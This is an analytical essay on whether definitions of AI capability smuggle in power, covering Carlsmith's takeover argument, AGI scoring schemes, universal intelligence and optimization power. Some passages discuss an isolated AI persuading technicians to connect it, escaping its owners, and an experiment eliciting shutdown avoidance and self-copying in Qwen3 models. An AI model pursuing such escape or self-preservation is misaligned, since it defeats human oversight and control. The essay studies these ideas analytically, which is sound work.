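Their view of alignment changed less. In 2025 they had already given it a limited role and argued for resilience. They now describe alignment as one defence among many, with society's resilience as the central one.

The new essay also makes it harder to count on bottlenecks as a safeguard. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how institutions could make drug testing faster. If institutions remove bottlenecks to get the benefits of AI, they may also let capability turn into power sooner.

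Some routes to harm already avoid the bottlenecks. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (May 2026), noted that an attacker does not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, which also distinguishes the two hacking worlds. An AI system that had escaped its owners' control would not have to wait for organisations either.

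### Ability and ableness

The philosopher Peter Morriss makes a similar distinction in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), a book about power in general. Morriss separates *ability*, which is what someone could do under the right conditions, from *ableness*, which is what they can do as things stand. A surgeon stranded on an island without instruments has the ability to remove an appendix but lacks the ableness. If a ship arrives with a medical kit, the surgeon gains the ableness without learning anything new.

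The machine on the isolated server is in much the same position as the surgeon. It may have the ability to outwit every general alive, but it currently cannot give orders to any soldiers. Capability, meaning what a system can do when given a task and the means to attempt it, is a kind of ability. The power that humans would lose in an AI takeover is ableness, since it concerns what people and AI systems can each do in their actual circumstances.

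Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of power is also ambiguous in Morriss's terms. "The ability to modify one's environment" could mean what an AI system could do with the right equipment and permissions (its "ability") or what it can do with the ones it has (its "ableness"). Their proposals for control make sense only on the second reading, because cutting off a system's network access removes much of its ableness but none of its ability.

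Carlsmith uses the word "power" in yet another sense. He counts money and computing resources as forms of power, and these are among the things that turn an ability into ableness. Morriss, following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, warns against confusing a power with whatever gives someone that power, a mistake known as the *vehicle fallacy*. A prisoner, for example, may own a fortune and be able to do very little with it.

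A harder problem for separating capability from power is that ability may itself depend on a system's surroundings. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include tools, language and other agents. If the context changes, the agent's performance will generally change too. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view when they say that people use technology to increase their capabilities. A language model with a web browser and a code editor can do things that the bare model cannot, so any account of what the system can do must specify its tools.

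Evaluators can avoid this problem by defining a system's capability as what it does with a standard set of tools. They can then ask separately what it could do with the access it really has and against the opponents it really faces. The distinction is then between two contexts rather than between what is inside the machine and what is outside it. Two evaluators who choose different tools may disagree about the same system's capability without either being mistaken.

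### Skills that change the situation

The best reply to Drexler, and to Narayanan and Kapoor, is that a skilled system can change its own situation. A persuasive machine that could talk to a technician might get itself connected to the internet, whereas the surgeon's skill won't bring a ship to the island. Skill at strategy would help the machine choose which technician to approach and when. It might also invent its own tools. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, suggested that a superintelligence's greater intellect, together with whatever it invented, might make it "unstoppably powerful". If human power comes from tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, a system that was better than people at inventing them could gain power that way, provided it could get someone or something to build them.

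This reply can be put in Morriss's terms. If the machine could persuade the technician to plug in the cable today, then in one sense it is able to leave the server today, even though the cable is still unplugged. Anyone assessing its power has to consider the permissions it could get as well as the ones it has.

The relative importance of skill and situation varies from case to case. Suppose a system can control a company's bank accounts only if five people approve in turn. If it has a 50% chance of persuading each of them, it gets all five approvals about 3% of the time. If it has a 90% chance with each, it succeeds 59% of the time. The company's rules are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from skill.

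If the weaker persuader tries the same thing at a hundred companies that don't share information, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first refusal leads someone to shut the system down everywhere, the chance falls back to 3%. The difference comes entirely from the situation, since the system's skill is the same in both cases.

Defenders can therefore plan for a persuasive system to some extent. Davis recommends using conventional, well-understood programs to run the power grid and nuclear weapons, and giving machines an off switch that they cannot block. Measures like these reduce the number of people an AI could usefully persuade, but not to zero, because somebody still has to maintain the grid and somebody has to decide when to use the switch.

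How easily capability can be separated from power depends on the skill. Playing chess or proving theorems mostly leaves a program's access and its rivals' strength unchanged, at least until somebody uses the results, so connecting these skills to power requires describing a further step. Persuasion, strategy and hacking are harder to separate from power, because success at them often consists in gaining access to something or changing what other people do. They are also among Carlsmith's examples of power-granting tasks, so the separation is weakest for the systems that worry him most.

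Even these skills are useful only in some circumstances. A machine that nobody talks to cannot persuade anyone, and Carlsmith himself lists many reasons why a system that seeks power might not get it. Other people's AI systems will also affect what these skills can achieve. A technician who hears a surprisingly good argument for plugging in a cable could ask a second AI system to look for a flaw in it, which would help as long as the two systems were not working together.

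## Definitions of capability that do not mention power

Persuasion, strategy and hacking are hard to separate from power, and Carlsmith's definition selects them because they bring power. An author could avoid any suspicion of circularity by defining capability without selecting such tasks. Researchers have tried defining it by lists of mental abilities, standards that cover every task, formulas for success at achieving goals, and scores on stated tests.

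A definition of capability can depend on power without using the word. One way to check is to imagine giving a system more money, better tools or wider access without changing its program. If its score would rise, the definition at least partly measures power. Another is to look at how the author chose and weighted the tasks, because an author can favour tasks that bring power without saying so.

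### Lists of mental abilities

Before defining advanced capability, Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He adds in a footnote that he does not mean anything broader, such as "solving problems" or "achieving objectives". If intelligence meant achieving objectives, a machine more intelligent than people would by definition be better at achieving them, but in Carlsmith's sense a machine could be better than people at deduction and memory and still fail at most of what it attempted.

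Carlsmith accepts that intelligence in this sense has many dimensions, but thinks one thing can still be more intelligent than another, just as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack. That works when one thing is better in nearly every respect, though it is less helpful for a system that knows far more than any person but cannot remember what it did yesterday.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns a list of this kind into a score. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. It comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on tests of human mental ability.

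| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in attention | 2 | 4 |
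| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent and accurate recall | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues do not appear to have considered power when they chose these abilities. The abilities come from tests that psychologists give to people, and the researchers weighted them equally to favour breadth. They left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators. Giving a system a large bank balance would not help it recall a story or solve an equation.

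Some of the abilities would still be useful for gaining power. A good strategist needs to plan, and a good manipulator needs to work out what other people believe. But these are only two of the five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, which counts for 10 points. Speed also counts for 10 points, and it includes how quickly and accurately a system can move a mouse pointer.

As a result, the total score is a poor guide to danger. A system that could not see, hear or store new memories would score at most 70, even if it beat every human at hacking. A system that scored 100 might only match one well-educated adult, who poses no threat to humanity. A million copies of that system might pose one, but they would get the same score as a single copy. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer the score as a measure of danger, and they say it does not directly predict automation either.

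Other researchers have criticised the equal weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that, under simple averaging, an exceptional score for one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain new information is generally intelligent, however many points it earns for speed. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would reduce GPT-5's total to zero, because it scored zero for memory storage.

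Two papers show how much depends on such choices. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates AI systems on eight dimensions, with an adjustable setting for how much the weakest ability matters. At the lowest setting, strengths make up for weaknesses, and raising it gives the weakest ability more weight. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but gives sensory and motor skill half the weight in its score for generality. A program with perfect scores for reasoning and none for sensory and motor skill would get half marks. On the list that Hendrycks and colleagues use, having no motor skill would not lower its score.

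None of these definitions weights abilities by the power they confer. But someone forecasting danger would need a reason to choose one set of weights over another, and the obvious reason would be how much each ability helps a system affect the world. Weighting abilities that way would make the definition depend on power.

The memory score also shows that tools matter even for mental abilities. Reynolds says that many current models rely on very long inputs or retrieval from an outside store, and regards this as faking persistence. A system might need a file of notes to recall next week a story it heard today, so an evaluator has to decide whether the file is part of the system's memory or a separate tool.

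The figures are also getting old. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025. GPT-5's score of 57 describes one model from that year and should not be taken as a measure of what AI could do by late 2026.

### Standards that cover every task

Carlsmith's preferred threshold, at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than workers, describes a level of automation rather than a single system. A thousand machines that each did one job could meet it, as could one machine that did all thousand jobs.

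The standard includes tasks that grant power along with tasks like gardening and proofreading, so nobody has to select tasks for the power they grant. Machines that fully met it would be better than human workers at research, hacking and persuasion. But they would not necessarily have advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense, which requires outperforming the best humans. For example, a machine could write better campaign plans than most political consultants without matching the best one.

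The word "roughly" still allows power to affect how readers apply the definition. Suppose machines are better and cheaper than people at 990 of the 1,000 kinds of task people do. Most readers would probably say that the machines meet the standard if the other ten are things like judging wine. But a reader worried about AI takeover might well disagree if the ten include military strategy, hacking and political persuasion. That reader would be weighting the tasks by the power they grant, even though the definition does not mention power.

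Requiring machines to be cheaper than people makes the standard depend on prices. If a machine translates a page for $2 and a human translator charges $3, the machine passes. If a shortage of chips then raises its cost to $4, it fails, though it translates as well as before. Cost affects how many copies people will run, so it affects danger somewhat. But a government might pay almost anything for a machine that was the best military strategist in the world, and that machine could be dangerous while it was still expensive.

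How a task is described also matters. A system could write a speech that persuades voters in an experiment through skill alone, but winning the next presidential election also depends on money, allies and the law on who may stand. If winning elections counts as a task, machines that do every task better than people would by definition be able to take a great deal of power, which is much of what premise 5 in Carlsmith's argument is meant to establish. If only speechwriting and similar work counts, the author still has to explain how good speeches would bring the machines power.

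An author can therefore keep power out of this standard by describing tasks as work rather than as results, and by reading "any" strictly. But a very strict standard may be met too late to serve as a warning, since machines could be a threat while people were still better at some tasks, such as plumbing.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under Patel's similar definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person ever. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids that result by giving every agent the same starting position.

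In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses in each round how many of two coins will land heads, and gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time, but a good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. The agent's aim is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it.

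An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
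- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent gets in that environment on average, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
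- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), or upsilon, is the agent's final score.

The weights make simple environments count the most. Suppose describing a simple pattern game takes 5 bits and describing chess takes 15 (real programs would be longer). The pattern game then has a weight of 1/32 and chess 1/32,768. If a chess program earns the full reward at chess, a simple learner earns half the reward in the pattern game, and neither earns anything elsewhere, the chess program scores about 0.00003 and the learner about 0.016, roughly 500 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, below a basic program that mostly repeats whatever has worked best so far.

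Extra money or access would not raise an agent's score, because every agent enters the same environments with the same possible actions. Stalin's offices and secret police would be part of an environment, and he would be compared with other agents put in his place. The score also does not depend on how well other agents perform, so a rival's progress cannot lower it.

Skill at gaining power still raises the score, because an agent can collect more reward in some of the environments in E by capturing resources or outwitting opponents. For a formal measure of power, Carlsmith refers readers to Turner and colleagues (2020). Their measure takes roughly the reverse approach. It fixes the agent's position in a sequence of decisions and averages how well an ideal agent could do from there across many possible goals.

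As a definition, universal intelligence barely depends on power, but it is very hard to use. Its formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls it only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would do, and suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. If that is right, the formula may measure something other than what gave humans control over other species.

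### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on which computer runs it. Legg and Hutter note that changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can run a program that imitates the other. For reasonable machines they expect this number to be small. But an environment's weight halves with every extra bit, so even ten extra bits would divide it by 1,024.

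Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They consider an agent that always makes the same first move, say "left", and construct an environment in which going left means getting no reward ever again and any other first move brings the full reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, for example 99.9%. An agent that goes left scores at most 0.001, whatever else it can do, and one that goes right and never does anything useful again scores at least 0.999. Even AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another.

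They also prove that any rule a computer can follow, even "do nothing", will score as close to the maximum as one likes on some reference machine. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule and withholds all reward once the agent does anything else.

Nobody would choose such a machine for a real test, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. One mathematician tried to define one and failed because his equations had no solution of the kind he needed. One could instead require that a standard machine can imitate the chosen one with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the resulting theory of intelligence is relative.

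Choosing a reference machine means choosing which environments matter most. Someone worried about AI takeover might pick a machine on which worlds with banks, governments and computer networks have short descriptions. The scores would be much more relevant to that concern, but they would largely measure success in worlds where success often depends on gaining power. If the machine favoured simple puzzles instead, the scores would probably depend less on power, but they would probably also be less useful for predicting what an AI system could do on Earth.

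### Yudkowsky's optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring an agent by the outcome it brings about. He ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that happened. This fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done at least as well. The smaller it is, the greater the agent's *optimization power*, which Yudkowsky expresses in bits. An agent that gets the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes scores 10 bits, because the chance of getting that outcome at random is 1/1,024, or 1/2¹⁰.

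Suppose an architect has ranked 1,024 possible houses for a plot of land. With $10,000 and hand tools, the best house the architect can build is 64th on the list. A random pick would do at least as well one time in 16, so the architect's optimization power is 4 bits. With $1 million and a building crew, the architect can build the top-ranked house, which raises the figure to 10 bits. The architect reasons equally well in both cases, so the extra 6 bits come entirely from the money and the crew. Optimization power is therefore partly a measure of power in the ordinary sense.

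One of Yudkowsky's readers asked what distinguished intelligence, on his account, from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a village idiot with the password to an enormous abandoned bank account would have far more optimization power than Einstein. A third described a vastly intelligent AI that had sensors but no way to affect anything outside itself, which would score zero, like the machine on the isolated server.

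Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits an agent achieves in any one area. In an earlier essay, *Optimization* (2008), he suggested defining intelligence as *efficient* optimization, measured by dividing optimization power by the resources used. In the architect's case, this overcorrects for wealth. The architect achieves 0.4 bits per $1,000 with $10,000 but only 0.01 with $1 million, and so is 40 times less intelligent by this measure when richer.

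It is also unclear what counts as a resource. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), one of Yudkowsky's follow-up essays, argued that this depends on the agent's ultimate goal, because something is a resource only if using it up means giving up something else the agent wants.

A more promising correction, which Yudkowsky mentions only briefly, is to compare the agent's plan with the other plans it could have followed. If the architect has 256 possible plans with either budget and picks the best one each time, the score is 8 bits in both cases, because money improves the alternatives as well as the chosen plan. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) allows a similar comparison by measuring results against a default, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. The choice of default determines how much of an agent's existing wealth counts as its own achievement.

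Comparing plans would still make the village idiot's plan look brilliant, because the right password is one of an enormous number of things a person could type.

An AI can also have enormous power but score low on optimization power. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal was that a certain coin would not come up heads on its next toss. Half of the possible outcomes satisfy that goal, so the AI can score at most about one bit. If it vaporised the coin and then built a shell of machinery around the Sun to make sure the coin was gone, it would control most of the energy in the solar system and still score about one bit.

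It may not matter for Yudkowsky's purposes that the measure counts tools and access. In *Optimization*, he says that the idea of a powerful optimization process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. A machine that can steer the world matters whether it succeeds through reasoning or through access. But anyone who forecasts such a machine has to explain how it will get that access, and predicting better reasoning alone does not explain this.

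### Success on a stated test

People who evaluate AI systems often want a more modest definition. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". He prefers this term to "intelligence", which he thinks may bring in assumptions from biology and lead to tautological conclusions. The protocol sets the tasks, instructions, any tools and scoring rules. It can cover any tasks, so whether it measures power depends on what the evaluator includes.

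Small changes to a test protocol can have large effects on the results. Hoscilowicz gave several versions of Qwen3, an openly available language model, 76 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown and copying themselves, each with a short added instruction. A second AI model judged that one version showed such behaviour in about 82% of responses when instructed to protect its ability to finish the task, and in about 3% when instructed to be transparent and accept being overridden. The experiment measured what models tend to do rather than how well they can do it, but wording can also change scores on tests of skill.

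Whether a model counts as capable of a task also depends on how many attempts it gets. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability if the model can solve it reliably within a computing budget. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 1% of its attempts. It will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but 300 independent attempts give it about a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once, which is enough if someone can recognise the right answer. If an evaluator doesn't fix the budget, the same model will therefore seem more capable when its user can pay for more attempts.

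The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) ask what people mean when they say that a model can do something. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* uses the example of Kevin, who is supposed to be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To check this, someone has to decide which vases to show Kevin and what counts as a right answer. Someone evaluating an AI model similarly has to choose a set of problems and a standard of success. Without these, the claim that the model has the capability is too vague to test.

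A model does not lose a skill because someone words a question badly, just as a person does not lose the ability to spot forgeries when the light is poor. Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model has a capability in general if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions. Suppose a model answers 20% of medical questions correctly with one prompt, 60% with another and 95% with a third, and an evaluator requires 90%. The model has the general capability because it passes with the third prompt, but it lacks that capability in a hospital's product that always uses the first.

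An accidental success does not show that a model has a capability. If a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, it will give the right answer without adding the numbers. An evaluator can discover this by changing 23 to 24, because the answer will stay the same. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as being directed at the task. They describe such a model as "trying" to do the task, but do not mean that it has intentions.

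Under this proposal, an evaluator ignores responses that are not directed at the task. For example, a model's refusal to write a computer virus does not show that it cannot write one. This separates what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. Carlsmith's argument depends on that distinction because capability and power-seeking appear in different premises.

But the phrase "some set of background conditions" needs limits. Background conditions can include other software that carries out a model's instructions. If that software already held a bank's passwords, almost any model that could type an amount of money would be able to rob the bank. Harding and Sharadin treat the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that very complex surrounding software creates a new model. On that approach, the ability to rob the bank belongs to the combined system, and most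 of that system's power comes from the passwords.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a framework by Morris and colleagues for rating progress towards AGI, by contrast includes the principle that evaluators should judge a system's potential, not its deployment. The machine on the isolated server would then get the same rating before and after someone connected it to the internet, though evaluators would still have to specify its tools.

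Harding and Sharadin also want tests to resemble the conditions in which people will use a model, which is called *ecological validity*. This makes it harder to keep power out of the measurement. If an evaluator tests hacking programs against the same software every year, the results can be compared across years but gradually become less informative about real attacks. Testing the programs against current defences, as Carlsmith's view of hacking ability would require, gives more relevant results, but those results partly measure a program's power over its opponents.

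### How free of power these definitions are

| Definition | Effect of giving the system more resources | How power can still come in | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of mental abilities | Little, apart from aids such as a notes file | Through the weights | The total can hide a dangerous specialist |
| Standard covering every task | Little, if tasks are work and not results | Through the exceptions allowed | Danger may come before machines meet it |
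| Universal intelligence | None | Through the reference machine | Nobody can calculate it |
| Optimization power | Can raise the score a great deal | Directly, through the outcome | It mixes skill with wealth and access |
| Success on a stated test | Depends on what the test allows | Through the tasks, tools and opponents | Results may not hold outside the test |

Definitions based on lists of mental abilities or on universal intelligence come closest to leaving power out. They also need the most additional argument to connect them to whether AI could disempower people. An author who starts from either must show that a high score carries over to tasks such as hacking and strategy, and that doing those tasks well would bring power. An author who starts from a strict all-task standard needs to show only the second point, because the standard already includes those tasks. Optimization power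 needs the least additional argument, but only because it already counts much of a system's power.

A definition of capability can depend on someone's choice of environments or test conditions, as all of these do, without measuring how much power the system has. Those conditions might include a set of puzzles, a time limit and a choice of tools. A chess player's rating similarly depends on the rules of chess and the opponents the player has faced, but it doesn't measure the player's influence over the world. The relevant questions are whether the evaluator chose the conditions for the power they involve and whether the system could improve its score by gaining more power.

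## Whether the argument from capability to power is circular

Carlsmith defines capability in terms of tasks that grant power, so a sceptic might suspect that he has assumed what he needed to show.

"Circular" can mean at least three things here. A definition is circular if it uses the term it defines. An argument begs the question if one of its premises already contains the conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept the premise. An explanation is empty if it only renames the effect. In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, a would-be doctor says opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to make people sleep. An argument can have any of these faults without the others.

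Nobody seems to have made these charges against Carlsmith's definition of capability in print, so they remain objections to test. Thorstad criticises the argument at length, but he targets the claim about power-seeking. The closest published complaint is about the word "power", not advanced capability. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who notes that on some definitions it is "tautological" that power would be useful.

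### Circular definition

Carlsmith defines advanced capability in terms of certain tasks, chooses those tasks for the power they grant, and explains power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. The definition is not circular, because the account of power does not mention advanced capability.

Even if some skills count as a form of power on a broad reading of that account, this only makes some capabilities examples of power. It doesn't make the definitions circular, just as it isn't circular for a dictionary to define a tool as something that helps people do work and a hammer as a tool for driving nails.

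A different problem with the broad reading is that a skill could count as power-granting simply because having it is a kind of power, even if nobody had shown that using it brings money or allies. Carlsmith's examples suggest that he means something narrower, since hacking and persuasion grant power because of what people can get by doing them.

### Whether a premise contains the conclusion

An argument begs the question when a single premise assumes the conclusion. It isn't enough that the premises together contain the conclusion, since in one sense that is true of every valid argument. We can test whether Carlsmith's argument begs the question by asking whether a reasonable person could accept premise 1, that people will be able to build APS systems, and still reject premise 5, that such systems will permanently disempower nearly everyone.

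An exchange with the researcher Ben Garfinkel shows that Carlsmith deliberately left room for that combination. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel suggested a neater definition, under which an APS system can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant and lasting power over its users. If such a prediction is accurate, the power is already within the system's reach. Accepting that people could build these systems would therefore mean accepting that AI could take lasting control of at least some humans.

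Carlsmith replied that he had defined "advanced" relative to today's world to allow for a future in which everyone has strengthened their defences. APS systems that would have been relatively powerful in 2021 might then exist without getting much power. In that future premise 1 is true and premise 5 is false, so premise 1 cannot contain premise 5. Garfinkel's version would contain much more of premise 5, though not all of it, because power over a system's users is not power over humanity.

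The credences fit this reading. If premise 1 contained premise 5, the credence for premise 5 would have to be 100%, but Carlsmith gives it 40%, even assuming premise 4, that misaligned systems have already done something like a trillion dollars of damage. By his numbers, someone who grants only premise 1 should see about an 8% chance that humanity will lose power by 2070 in the way he describes (80% × 40% × 65% × 40%). Much of the reduction from 100% to 8% comes from doubts about motives, so the 40% better reflects his view of the step from seeking power to holding all of it.

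Thorstad and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who both reviewed the report, gave almost the same credence to premise 1, 75% and 77%. For premise 5, Thorstad gave 0.5% and Kokotajlo gave 95%. They may have understood the premises somewhat differently, but a gap that wide would be hard to explain if accepting premise 1 already committed a reader to premise 5.

The charge of circularity still has some merit. Premise 1 contains part of the conclusion, since machines that outdo the best humans at work that gives people power are partway to having power themselves. The forecasts behind Carlsmith's 65% are not about APS systems, and he gives no separate argument that general AI progress would reach the power-granting tasks. A reader could easily overlook this gap because the definition of APS systems already includes those tasks. But the gap does not make the argument circular, since someone could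 fill it without first assuming that AI will disempower people.

### What the definition leaves open

Carlsmith himself calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", especially on large scales. There are at least four ways a system could meet his definition and still not disempower humanity.

Significant power is much less than power over everyone. A senator and the head of a large bank both have significant power, but neither has disempowered the rest of us. Carlsmith calls the human position "tenuous" when basically all of the most capable APS systems are seeking power in misaligned ways and such systems control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. Outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks implies neither condition.

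One agent can also have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each can therefore bring about any order, so each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Tarsney adds that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. How much power humans would lose as AI systems gained it therefore depends on how far the two want incompatible things, which the definition of advanced capability doesn't specify.

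It also matters who receives the power. Carlsmith's definition refers to tasks that "grant significant power" without specifying a recipient. Suppose an AI system designs a battery that holds twice as much energy as any other, and the company that owns the patent becomes rich. The system has performed a power-granting task better than any human engineer, but it has no more power than before. The clever chimpanzees in Carlsmith's thought experiment gain influence because people come to depend on them, but that dependence is a further step, which people could partly control. Carlsmith's estimate excludes scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong humans. If the power from these tasks goes mainly to the owners, the danger might still be large, but it would not be the danger in premise 5.

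The comparison with "the best humans" is ambiguous. Garfinkel pointed out, and Carlsmith agreed, that individuals do not really perform tasks like engineering. Thousands of people with different skills, and many pieces of software, helped to develop the International Space Station. "Outperforms the best humans at engineering" could therefore mean that a system beats the best single engineer or the best engineering organisation. On the first reading, the system might still lose to any well-equipped company. The second reading fits Carlsmith's remark that the system should be able to more or less fully automate the task. On that reading, the system already outperforms companies at engineering, so much less of the gap between capability and power remains. It helps to choose a reading before assigning premise 1 a probability, because the second makes premise 1 less likely and premise 5 more likely.

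Finally, the world will have changed by the time people deploy these systems. Carlsmith told Garfinkel that stronger defences could help humans, but a power-seeking system might also find other misaligned systems to cooperate with.

### Explanations that rename their effect

Suppose an AI system has taken control of a country, and someone explains that it could do so because it had advanced capability. If "advanced capability" meant only "whatever enables a system to gain power", this explanation would be as empty as saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

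Bales and colleagues come fairly close to giving a circular explanation. They ask why an AI that sought power might get it, and their first answer is that it might have "supercapability", meaning great skill at tasks useful for gaining power. (Drexler uses the word in a different sense.) Taken alone, this answer amounts to saying that AI might gain power because it would be good at gaining power.

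But Bales and colleagues accompany it with examples, including misinformation campaigns, new military technology and profits from the stock market. A reader who thinks no trading program could beat the market for long therefore has a specific claim to dispute. Carlsmith's definition likewise comes with a list of tasks, and the explanation comes from the list rather than the definition. "It took control because it could break into any network in the country" is a real explanation, and investigators could find out that it was false.

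Even the would-be doctor's answer has a little content, since it implies that the opium, not tiredness, caused the sleep. Similarly, saying that an AI system gained power through skill implies that it did not do so through sheer numbers or because people handed power over, the other two routes that Bales and colleagues describe.

Biologists have faced a similar charge of circularity. If the "fittest" organisms are just the ones that survive and reproduce, then "the survival of the fittest" means only that survivors survive. The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty answered in 1979 that fitness is a *propensity*, a tendency that an organism has in a particular environment whether or not it is realized. Roughly, it is the organism's expected number of offspring. A bird with an even chance of raising four chicks or none has a fitness of two, although it will never raise exactly two. If lightning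 kills one of two identical twins and the other has a large family, the twins were still equally fit.

Advanced capability can be read in the same way, as a tendency to gain power by performing certain tasks in a certain environment. A system could have that tendency and never gain power, perhaps because its owners switched it off. The claim that a system gained power because of its capability could therefore be false, so the claim isn't empty. This reading also explains why the environment matters so much. Dark moths were fitter than pale ones in woods blackened by soot, but lost that advantage when the air became cleaner. Similarly, a system that would have had a strong tendency to gain power in the world of 2021 might have a weak one by the time someone builds it.

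The comparison helps biologists more than it helps Carlsmith. Biologists can see a moth's colour before they count how many dark and pale moths survive, and can then trace the difference in survival to colour. Researchers can also test an AI system's hacking skill in advance, but nobody has watched thousands of systems try to take power. Estimates of how much power that skill would bring rest largely on how much it has brought people, who start out with bodies and legal rights.

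### Whether power is useful by definition

Gallow's complaint applies to a different part of the argument, Carlsmith's remark that power is useful "almost by definition". If the remark is a tautology, it may seem too weak to support any prediction about what AI systems will do.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery gives the probability of each possible outcome. Suppose situation B offers every lottery that situation A does and some others as well. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose B than A. He admits that the result is elementary, but some of its consequences are not obvious from the definition. For example, such an agent may be willing to take a risk to get into situation B. The result also covers survival, since a destroyed agent can only do nothing, while a surviving one can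 usually choose between doing nothing and doing something else.

The claim starts to fail for choices that close off some options while opening others, as most real choices do. In an example based on one of Tarsney's proofs, an agent faces four possible outcomes. In the first situation, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

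| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance of a good outcome if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any outcome except one | 100% | 83% |
| Wants one particular outcome | 33% | 50% |

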